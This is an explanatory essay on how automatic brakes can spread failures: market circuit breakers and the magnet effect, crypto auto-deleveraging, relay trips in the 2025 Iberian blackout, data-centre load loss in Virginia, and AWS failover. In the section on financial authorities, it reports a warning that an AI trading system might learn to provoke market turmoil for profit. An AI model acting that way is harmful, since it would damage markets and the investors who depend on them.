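As a price nears the threshold that triggers a halt, it often seems to be drawn toward it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known explanation, which does not depend on traders panicking.

In their model, investors trade with one another continuously, and some borrow to buy more shares. Borrowing is tolerable while they can sell at any moment, but if the market closes, a large fall during the closure could wipe them out. So they must sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before a halt begins. More cautious investors buy these shares, but only at a lower price. Everyone knows this in advance, so the lower price affects trading even before the halt.

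A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's own, shows how this can feed on itself. Suppose that an index started the day at 100 and a halt will come at 93. Investors think the shares are worth 96 if trading continues but only 90 if a halt locks them in. If *h* is the chance of a halt, the price is:

96(1 − *h*) + 90*h* = 96 − 6*h*

With a 10 per cent chance of a halt, the index stands at 95.4. If investors come to think there is a 50 per cent chance, that belief lowers the index to 93, which triggers the halt. Without the breaker, the index would have stayed at 96.

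In the full model, the price and the chance of a halt affect each other. The model predicts that volatility rises sharply near the threshold, along with trading activity and the risk of a sudden drop. The 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang concludes that a breaker makes the price more likely to reach the level that triggers it. According to MIT Sloan, where Chen teaches, the model also shows that a breaker generally lowers share prices. Whether investors are better off overall depends on why they trade. A halt does harm if it stops people from sharing risks sensibly, but it may do good if it stops foolish speculation.

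The magnet effect should be stronger when a halt lasts longer, since being locked in overnight is worse than being locked in for 15 minutes. The rush to China's 7 per cent threshold fits that. Individual Chinese stocks, which have their own daily limits, also provide some evidence. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their upper limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits grew sixfold when the index was 3 per cent from the breaker's threshold. Fear of a halt may also have done harm in New York in August 2015, although the market-wide breaker never tripped. Traders told Wilson and colleagues that they held back from buying partly because they feared the breaker would trip and leave them holding their purchases for an unknown time.

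Designers can weaken a threshold's pull on prices. Chinese regulators, for example, could have set the thresholds further apart or shortened the second halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering the halt at a chosen level of volatility instead of a chosen price. In its model, this reduces the effect because traders have no known price to race towards. Researchers have suggested hidden thresholds for networks of AI agents for similar reasons, although a trader who doesn't know the limit might start selling earlier to be safe. *Circuit breakers and market runs* treats where to set the threshold as the central question, because a badly chosen one may start the run it was meant to prevent.

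### March 2020

The best American test of the market-wide halt came during the Covid-19 pandemic. The halt had tripped only once before, in 1997. According to Sidley's *2020 Hindsight*, it tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time at the 7 per cent threshold and for 15 minutes. The mechanism worked on all four days, and no stock exchange kept trading by mistake, but it is harder to say whether the halts did any good.

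Prices don't clearly show whether the halts worked. On the first three days they rose slightly after the halt, then ended the day lower still. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy quotes the New York Stock Exchange's more favourable description of the same prices, in which the market settled near the 7 per cent mark for most of the day on three of the four days. On 16 March it fell almost twice as far. Neither a further fall nor a steady afternoon shows whether a halt worked, because a halt can't change the bad news behind the fall.

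Evidence from individual trades is more useful. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares how stocks changed around the halts. It finds that volatility and the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell both rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped on balance.

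The research arm of the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. This is direct evidence against the magnet effect, but WFE represents the exchanges that run the breakers. The Golub Center, by contrast, observed that the falls were large and sped up as they approached the threshold.

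Both observations could be accurate. Prices may fall faster because the news is bad and few people are buying, even if nobody is racing to beat the halt. March 2020 is also a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within about six minutes of the opening, when the market was absorbing overnight news, so the index had hardly any time to approach the threshold gradually. Only the midday halt on 18 March resembled the situation in the model, and one case is not enough to settle the question.

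An expert quoted in IFLR's *Primer US market circuit breakers* called most of the halts "totally unnecessary", and Chen has asked why regulators should pause a market so often during a real economic shock. The flash crash was a mechanical failure, and a five-second pause gave buyers time to notice that shares had become far too cheap. In March 2020, shares were falling because much of the world economy was closing, which a 15-minute halt couldn't change. The exchanges' working group nevertheless judged that the halts had worked as intended and recommended keeping them, and the SEC made the rules permanent in 2022.

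The decision seems reasonable, because the four 15-minute halts in a month stopped trading for a total of one hour and the best evidence suggests a modest benefit. But those four days don't show that the halt would be harmless if it tripped often or lasted all day.

### Automatic deleveraging on 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges in many countries, with no halt that covers all of them. If one exchange stopped trading, its customers would be unable to close their positions while prices kept moving on the others. So crypto exchanges use brakes that close individual positions and leave the market running.

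Much cryptocurrency trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Every contract has a "long" side, which gains when the price rises, and a "short" side, which gains when it falls. Traders put down a small deposit. If a trader has $10 behind a $100 long position, a 10 per cent fall uses up the deposit, so the exchange forcibly closes the position before that point, which is called liquidation. This protects the exchange from one trader's losses, but it also adds to a cascade, because selling into a falling market pushes the price down towards the next trader's limit.

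If the price falls too fast, the exchange can't sell in time, and the position loses more than its deposit. An insurance fund covers the shortfall until it runs out. The exchange then uses automatic deleveraging, in which it picks traders on the winning side, generally those with the largest profits and the most borrowing, and closes their positions against the losing ones. This needs no sale on the open market, so it does cut the link by which the failure spreads, but the winning traders lose positions they wanted to keep.

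On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The true total was probably higher, since some exchanges publish only part of their liquidations. On Hyperliquid, one of the largest venues for perpetual futures, automatic deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. The exchange was not left with debts it couldn't cover. It had not used automatic deleveraging across its main accounts in more than two years of operation, so most customers had never seen it happen there before.

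A profitable short is often one side of a hedge. Suppose a trading firm owns $1 million of a coin and holds a $1 million short position in it, so gains on one cancel losses on the other. If the coin falls 20 per cent, the firm loses $200,000 on its coins and gains $200,000 on the short, which puts the short high on the exchange's list. The exchange closes the short and pays out the gain. If the firm's coins then lose another $200,000 in value, the firm bears the whole loss. It can accept that risk, open a new short in a chaotic market, or sell its coins, which would renew the selling pressure that the brake was meant to relieve. The exchange can't allow for the hedge because it usually can't see coins that the firm keeps elsewhere.

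Traders whose short positions were closed near the bottom took their profits at almost the best possible moment. If the positions had stayed open, the traders would have lost some of that profit as prices recovered. But the firms that hedge most carefully are also the ones that supply other traders with prices, and a brake that may close their hedges gives them a reason to withdraw from the market early.

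Tarun Chitra, who heads the risk-modelling company Gauntlet, analysed the Hyperliquid records in *Autodeleveraging* (2025). He proves that no rule of this kind can fully keep the exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly all at once. He also estimates that Hyperliquid's method took over $600 million more from winning traders than solvency required. Hyperliquid's co-founder, Jeff Yan, rejected the analysis. The exact figure depends on the alternative used for comparison, and Chitra could choose his after seeing the day's records. The underlying criticism is harder to dismiss, because closing the top-ranked positions first puts a heavy burden on a few traders when slightly reducing many traders' positions might have been enough.

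Binance, the largest crypto exchange, let customers use a token called USDe, designed to stay at $1, as part of their deposits. During the crash, USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to $1 on other major venues. Binance valued deposits at the price on its own market, so some traders appeared to have lost a third of their security, and the system liquidated them. A wrong price had triggered the brake falsely. It can also keep a brake from triggering when it should, as the stale index did in August 2015. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation for this and similar failures in two other tokens, and changed how it calculates the prices. It says the worst of the market's fall came before USDe lost its value. If so, the faulty prices added to the damage but didn't start it.

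### What financial authorities say about AI trading

Trading firms have used automated programs for decades, and the program that sold E-Minis in 2010 was very simple. Financial authorities now worry that more capable AI will make many firms act alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms relying on the same few models or data could take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said that an AI system trading for profit might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely.

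A halt would give people time to intervene, but the firms' models would still be similar. If a hundred models sell for the same reason, they may all sell again when trading resumes. A model could also learn where the thresholds are and what usually happens near them, and selling early would then be rational. The magnet effect requires only that traders anticipate the halt, and software trained on data from every past halt may be very good at predicting one.

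Authorities have generally proposed adjusting halts instead of replacing them. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund recommended that regulators and exchanges design new volatility responses, including circuit breakers, for markets with more AI trading. In December 2025, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, from the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, listed stronger circuit breakers among its proposals, along with capital requirements, market-abuse rules and labels for products that use AI. Neither settles the practical details that made China's breaker fail, such as the gap between thresholds.

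In January 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for waiting to see what happens, and called for stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock driven by AI. These tests could also cover trading halts. An exchange could replay the orders of 24 August 2015 in a simulated market, let firms connect the models they actually use, and measure how many securities pause, how often they pause again, and how long exchange-traded funds take to return to the value of their holdings.

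## Power-grid relays and the Iberian blackout of 2025

A power grid has thousands of automatic brakes, and most of them protect a single piece of equipment. A brake can serve its owner well and still make things worse for everyone else, as happened when trading firms' computers stopped buying in August 2015. On 28 April 2025, automatic protection against high voltage disconnected generators in Spain one after another, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power about half a minute after the first large disconnection.

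### What a protective relay does

A protective relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point on the grid. If the reading stays past a threshold for longer than a set delay, the relay opens a circuit breaker, a physical switch that disconnects the line, transformer or generator the relay protects. Short circuits can wreck equipment before a person can respond. During a line fault in Virginia in July 2024, relays cleared six short circuits in 42 to 66 milliseconds each, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid.

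Most relays use only local measurements, which makes them fast and lets them work when communications fail. But local measurements at a solar farm don't show how urgently the grid needs the farm, and the farm's owner has little reason to take that into account. Suppose a needless disconnection costs the owner $20,000 in lost sales and a timely one saves $1.98 million in repairs. By the trip rule in the first section, the owner should disconnect once the chance of damage reaches 1 per cent. If every disconnection carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 billion blackout, it would do $5 million of harm on average. That is more than the repairs it could save, so disconnecting would never be worthwhile for society.

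Automatic load shedding, by contrast, protects the whole grid. When customers use more power than generators supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level (50 hertz in Europe). If it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves and the shortage gets worse. Load shedding prevents this by cutting off customers in steps, moving to more disruptive cuts only if the milder ones fail. Spain starts at 49.5 hertz with the pumps that refill hydroelectric reservoirs, because stopping them leaves no one without power. More pumps follow at 49.3 hertz, and factories and neighbourhoods at 49.

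### The 2003 blackout

Relays can spread a failure by responding to an overload as if it were a short circuit. The relays that protect long lines often divide voltage by current. A short circuit makes the current jump and the voltage drop, so the ratio falls. A line at 200,000 volts carrying 1,000 amps has a ratio of 200 ohms. If an overload triples the current and lowers the voltage by a tenth, the ratio falls to 60 ohms, and a relay set to trip below 70 ohms would disconnect the line even though it has no short circuit.

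On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected an overloaded line. The power moved to other lines, relays disconnected some of those for the same reason, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. American standards now require relay settings that leave more room for emergency loads.

### How the voltage rose in Spain

The Iberian cascade spread through voltage instead of overloaded lines. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which is measured in megavars and moves back and forth between equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply it, while generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it.

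ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The briefing slides for the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attribute the blackout to a combination of factors. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's account of the preceding half-hour, power flows twice began to swing back and forth across the grid between 12:03 and 12:22 p.m. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

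The swings had also pulled voltages down, so operators had switched off some shunt reactors. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand. Operators had asked for a gas plant in the south to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants made matters worse because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. In 48 seconds from 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this alone removed about 100 megavars of absorption. Several conventional power stations, which were supposed to respond to the voltage, absorbed less than the rules required. Then the relays began to trip:

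| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberian generators lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
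| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the Spanish grid collapses |

The plants connected through the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars. When they disconnected, the nearby grid voltage rose from about 418 to 424 kilovolts, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica. The next large trip came 19 seconds later, and another followed only about a second after that.

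Operators had no realistic chance of stopping this by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage in the last 38 seconds. The grid needed to absorb more reactive power within a second or two, but disconnecting generators had the opposite effect. The panel recommends that shunt reactors switch automatically and that renewable plants respond to voltage.

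The relays on the lines to France were one brake that did contain the failure. They disconnected Iberia once its generators had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, which was barely affected. But the direct-current link, which operators had set to a constant flow to calm the earlier swings, kept exporting 1,000 megawatts to France while Spain was running out of power. That was half as much as Spain had saved by shutting off its first group of pumps.

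### Did load shedding make the overvoltage worse?

Load shedding almost certainly raised the voltage further, but it didn't start the cascade. Customers' demand loads the lines, and much of their equipment absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting customers raises the voltage. Red Eléctrica says this happened during the blackout. The company has an interest in how blame is shared, but Albustami and Taha, drawing on the panel's report, also list the disconnection of pumps and customers among the changes that raised the voltage in the final minute. The Spanish government's report says only that load shedding may have contributed, according to Enlit. In an earlier disturbance in Spain, the voltage reached 450 kilovolts as lines to neighbouring grids tripped and load shedding began, Power Magazine reports.

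Load shedding was at most partly to blame for the blackout, because overvoltage trips had already removed about 2,010 megawatts of generation before the frequency reached the first load-shedding threshold. The first step then cut about 2,000 megawatts of pumping. That would have been a good response to an ordinary loss of generation, but it failed because generators kept disconnecting. How much load shedding affected the voltage is uncertain, partly because distribution companies gave Red Eléctrica too little data on how much load they had cut and when.

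Leaving customers connected would probably not have saved the grid either. Cutting load helps stop a fall in frequency, but it also raises voltage, which was already too high. The panel found that the load-shedding scheme, which measured only frequency, had worked as designed, and it recommended updating such schemes to handle fast voltage changes. A better scheme might connect reactors to lower the voltage as it cut load, or cut load first in areas where the voltage was lowest.

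Rooftop solar also makes load shedding less effective. If a neighbourhood uses 10 megawatts and its roofs produce 8, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 2 megawatts. If the roofs produce 12, disconnecting the neighbourhood makes the shortage 2 megawatts worse. The panel suggests blocking the disconnection of any neighbourhood that is sending power back to the grid.

### Did generators disconnect too early?

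Some generators disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. In most of the documented cases, the problem seems to have been how the relay was set up or where it measured the voltage, and there is little sign that relays failed to operate as set. The panel found that some plants had thresholds below the required level, and that some tripped instantly when a short delay would have kept them connected through a brief spike.

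Under a 2020 order, newer plants on Spain's 400-kilovolt grid must stay connected for at least an hour at 440 kilovolts, and for brief periods at up to 480. The Granada transformer tripped when the grid was at 417.9 kilovolts. Red Eléctrica lists this trip among five "inappropriate" disconnections.

The Granada relay may nevertheless have measured a real overvoltage. It protected the 220-kilovolt side of the transformer, where the voltage depends on a tap changer, which adjusts the transformer's ratio in steps. With the main grid at 418 kilovolts, the lower-voltage side would normally be at about 230. If the tap changer was still boosting the voltage by 10 per cent after the earlier dips, that side would have reached 253. Tap changers are designed to respond slowly to avoid needless operation (Bialek 2026). Red Eléctrica infers that a late tap change caused the trip. Several other trips are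 harder to judge because there are no measurements from the point where the plant joined the grid.

A single relay could also disconnect several plants. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that many renewable plants were connected to the grid through shared substations owned by other companies, and that overvoltage relays disconnected these substations during the cascade. In Seville, the loss of one such connection removed 550 megawatts of generation.

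Even perfectly set relays would have had little room for error. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Older plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, and newer ones up to 440. Red Eléctrica says relays typically need a margin of more than 2 per cent for measurement errors, which is almost 9 kilovolts. The Granada trip raised the local voltage by about 6 kilovolts. On a grid running at its upper limit, one such trip could raise the voltage at a neighbouring plant above its threshold.

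### Data centres that counted voltage dips

In Virginia, customers' own automatic brakes disconnected them from the grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line. Because many short circuits are temporary, automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The first attempts from the two ends coincided, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, including the original short circuit. Each time, the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for a fraction of a second.

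Data centres have batteries to bridge voltage dips, and most battery systems return to grid power once the voltage recovers. But some of these data centres also counted the dips. NERC found that they typically switched to backup power after three dips within a minute and stayed there until someone reconnected them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at once and stayed off for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load.

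Each brake made sense on its own, because reconnecting a line quickly avoids a long outage after a temporary fault, and three dips in a minute are a fair sign that the grid supply is unreliable. Together, they turned one broken line into a loss of demand equal to a large city's. The line's owner could have prevented this by trying to reconnect from only one end and waiting just over a minute between the later attempts, so that no three dips fell within a minute. That would have delayed the line's return after a temporary fault, and it would have worked only for data centres with the typical three-dip rule. NERC advises grid companies to consider such load losses when setting up automatic reconnection.

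The consequences in 2024 were mild. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that supplied reactive power. NERC was more worried about larger losses in future, and about a surge if so many data centres reconnected at once.

A larger loss came on 22 July 2026, again after a line fault in Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, reports that a first group of data centres disconnected 2,970 megawatts of load. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or 4 per cent. It took nine minutes to bring the balance of supply and demand back within limits, and the maximum allowed is 30 minutes.

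The second group's disconnection makes this a small cascade. It resembles Spain's because each disconnection raised the voltage for the equipment that remained. The PJM committee's chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. PJM had faced a similar problem with wind and solar plants, and in 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines to keep them connected during minor disturbances.

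### What NERC now requires

NERC's main response so far has been an alert issued on 4 May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). An earlier, milder alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing loads. NERC (2026) also found that planning studies did not predict the load losses. The May alert sets out seven "essential actions", starting with adding data centres' technical data and protection settings to planners' models.

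NERC's alert required grid companies to answer 33 questions by 3 August. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that companies face no penalty for failing to carry out the alert's actions, although NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says they must implement them. Data centres are not yet subject to any of NERC's standards. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes to change that by registering large computing loads as a new category of company.

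On 16 July, six days before the larger Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. According to PJM, this set will not include rules on which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC expects to add those rules in 2027. The rule that would most directly prevent another such event therefore comes last, while data centres are growing quickly. Starting with better data is still defensible, because a regulator needs to know how the equipment behaves before setting a limit.

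### How often relays get it wrong

NERC calls it a misoperation when a protection system doesn't work as intended, whether it trips needlessly, too slowly or not at all. It tracks a rate for each region by dividing misoperations by total protection system operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). In western North America, the rate was 4.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, with 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. In the region overseen by MRO, another NERC regional body, the rate was nearly 6 per cent in 2024, the lowest in six years. Bernhagen projected a similar figure for 2025 in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

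False trips are by far the most common type of relay misoperation, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, and incorrect settings are the main cause of false trips on lines. Still, about 19 in 20 relay operations are correct, whereas nearly every trip of the hypothetical brake in the first section was false. Short circuits are common and usually produce currents well above normal, so relays have an easier task than a brake that must detect a rare and subtle danger.

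Even a low misoperation rate can cause trouble in a large disturbance, when many protection systems operate. If 20 systems operate and each has an independent 4.3 per cent chance of misoperating, the chance of at least one misoperation is 58 per cent. In 2024, 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC reported (57 per cent) involved a misoperation, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*. The close match is partly luck, because a misoperation can turn a minor fault into a reportable event.

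The rate also leaves out some important failures. In Virginia in 2024, the grid's relays detected and cleared all six short circuits properly, so those operations would count as successes. The data centres' switching to backup power doesn't count as a misoperation, because their equipment isn't part of the grid's protection system. So a region could report an excellent rate in a year when customers' brakes repeatedly destabilised its grid.

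### Testing relays one at a time

Technicians test a relay by feeding it artificial currents and voltages and checking that it trips at the right level and after the right delay. Engineers also coordinate relays so that each trip disconnects only a small area, usually by simulating short circuits at many points on the grid. The relay nearest the fault should trip first. A backup farther away might wait an extra 0.3 seconds and trip only if the fault is still there.

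Relays are much harder to coordinate for overvoltage than for short circuits. A short circuit has a location, so one relay can be nearest to it, but high voltage can spread across a region and reach the thresholds of many relays at about the same time. Red Eléctrica says overvoltage relays on a densely connected grid like Iberia's can't be coordinated to isolate such an incident. Staggering their delays might still help by giving voltage controls time to act between trips.

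Testing a single relay would also have missed the main problem in Spain. A relay set to trip at 430 kilovolts passes its test if it trips at 430, even if the rules require the plant to stay connected at 440. Someone has to compare the setting with the rule and work out how a trip would affect neighbouring plants. The standard grid safety check covers whether the grid can survive the loss of any one large component, which is not enough if that loss causes relays to disconnect several more.

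Albustami and Taha propose a check that estimates the voltage at every overvoltage relay after each possible event and predicts which relays would trip next. They tested it on four standard grid models and a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points. It flagged every event that set off a second trip within the time the relays took to act. The results are promising but come from simulations, and an operator would need reliable settings and measurements from plants it doesn't own. If those data are missing, the method marks the plant as uncertain instead of assuming it is safe.

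There had been smaller warnings before the blackout. Between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, two railway transformers near Zaragoza disconnected as the voltage recovered, although the main grid was within its limits. Power Magazine reports that overvoltage trips of Spanish generators became more frequent from 2021 to 2023. Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez (2026) argue in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* that the causes can't be fully understood without examining the preceding days and months. The panel now wants operators to investigate every unexpected generator trip, even when it does no harm. Such investigations would probably have found some of the bad settings, since each small trip in effect tested a relay under real conditions.

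The official time threshold for a voltage violation was too long to catch this kind of failure. According to a section of the final report reposted by gruizlegal (2026) in *Informe final sobre el apagón*, the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds. Under the European classification, an overvoltage of that size counts as a violation only after 30 seconds.

The panel also recommends joint drills for grid operators and power producers, including realistic tests every three years of whether plants can restart without outside power. In April 2025, restart attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Phone systems at some distribution companies and power plants had stopped working, and solar plants that nobody could control made the small restarted grids unstable. Spain's transmission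 grid had collapsed in less than two minutes and was not fully restored until about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours later.

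## Automatic failover in the AWS outage of October 2025

Failover, an automatic brake, detects servers that seem to have failed and sends their traffic elsewhere. On the morning of 20 October 2025, it removed working servers in AWS's Northern Virginia region while capacity was already short, and engineers had to switch it off. They had repaired the fault that started the outage, an empty address record, seven hours before they switched failover off. Less than six months earlier, Spain's relays had similarly disconnected generators when the grid could least spare them.

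### The software circuit breaker

Programs in the cloud send requests to one another, and when one stops responding, the programs waiting for it can fail too. Suppose an online shop sends 50 requests a second to a payment service and waits up to 30 seconds for each reply. If the service stops responding, 1,500 requests will be waiting after 30 seconds, and they may use up the memory and connections that the rest of the shop needs.

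A software circuit breaker sits between the two programs and stops the hopeless requests. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes its three states. The names come from electrical switches, so "closed" means that requests get through:

| State | What happens to requests | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures in a set period |
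| Open | They fail immediately | A timer runs out |
| Half-open | A few go through as a trial | Enough successes close the breaker, and one failure reopens it |

Suppose the shop's breaker opens when more than 10 per cent of requests fail over 30 seconds. It then stays open for five seconds, the default in one of Microsoft's software libraries. If the payment service returns errors immediately, the breaker opens after about three seconds. If the service hangs, the breaker records no failures until the first requests time out half a minute later, by which time 1,500 requests are waiting. A breaker therefore needs short time-outs to be of much use.

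A breaker can also block requests that would have succeeded. If a database is split across eight machines and one fails, 12.5 per cent of requests fail. A single breaker with a 10 per cent threshold would open and block the other 87.5 per cent as well, so each machine should have its own breaker. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* adds that cutting off a service that can still answer some requests may slow recovery, and that a breaker makes a system harder to test by giving it two modes of behaviour.

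### How one request becomes 64

Programs usually respond to a failed request by trying again, which works well for a brief glitch. In an overload, the attempts multiply from layer to layer, as in the chain of AI agents described earlier. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a database beneath three layers of software, each making up to four attempts. A single click can therefore send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. The number reaches 64 only if every attempt fails, so the database gets the most extra work when it is least able to handle it.

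Retries at a single layer can also do damage. In another of Google's examples, a server can answer 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so it rejects 200, then 300. After ten seconds, 1,000 retries a second are arriving, although new requests never exceeded the server's capacity by more than 1 per cent.

Google recommends against retrying at several layers and suggests a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute for each process. A circuit breaker just above the database would also help, because once open it would block all 64 attempts. But the layers above would keep retrying unless they were programmed to stop when the breaker rejects a request.

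### The empty address record

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of servers. Because DynamoDB's servers change often, software keeps its DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which servers to use, and three programs called Enactors apply them. Each Enactor runs independently in a separate group of data centres, so the others can continue if one fails.

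Late on 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied the newest.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newest plan with its old one.
4. The fast Enactor cleaned up by deleting very old plans, including the one now in use.

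At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any server. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the record by hand.

Running three Enactors protected AWS if one broke down, but it also allowed two working ones to interfere with each other. A simple brake could have prevented most of the harm by refusing to publish an empty server list and keeping the previous one. It would hardly ever trip by mistake, because a large database almost never has a good reason to list no servers. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide and promised to fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect DNS plans before switching it back on.

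### A backlog that couldn't clear

Engineers had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records at 2:25. The outage officially lasted until 2:20 p.m., so the original fault accounts for less than a fifth of it. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Most of the delay came from these later problems:

| Pacific time, 20 October | Event |
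|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and begin restarting server managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers start again, but a network backlog builds up |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 a.m. | The network backlog clears |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch failover back on |

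AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A management program holds a temporary lease on each machine and has to check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks depended on the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually ran out while it was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

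When DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to restore leases across the whole region, but there were so many machines that attempts timed out before finishing and rejoined the queue. As an invented example, suppose the program can restore leases for 1,000 machines a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 4,000 machines in four minutes, but if 20,000 are waiting, it restores only 5,000 before the other 15,000 attempts expire. If it still spends time on each expired attempt, the replacements will expire too, and the program will stay fully busy without restoring any more leases.

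AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited new work and restarted some of the management computers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later.

### Removing working servers

New virtual servers need network settings before they can communicate, and the system that distributes those settings now also had a backlog. The delay affected AWS's Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic over many servers and relies on a separate system to check their health and remove any that fail. That morning the health-check system brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. Because a server that failed one check could pass the next, the system kept removing servers and putting them back.

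This switching overloaded the checking system. Its checks ran late, which tripped a larger brake that removes an entire availability zone, a separate group of data centres within the region. Suppose an application runs in three zones, each using 70 per cent of its capacity. If a false trip removes one zone, each of the other two needs 105 per cent of its capacity and is overloaded.

AWS's load balancers fail open when all the servers look unhealthy (see the first section). That rule probably gave little protection here, because the health check results kept alternating and some servers would have been passing at any given moment. AWS also has configurable thresholds that can make a load balancer fail open sooner.

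When many servers fail their health checks at once, the checks themselves may be at fault. AWS warns against health checks that include a service the application doesn't need, because a fault in that service could make every server look broken. But a company can't just leave failover off, because zones do sometimes fail outright. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an external power disruption hit a zone in London in October 2026.

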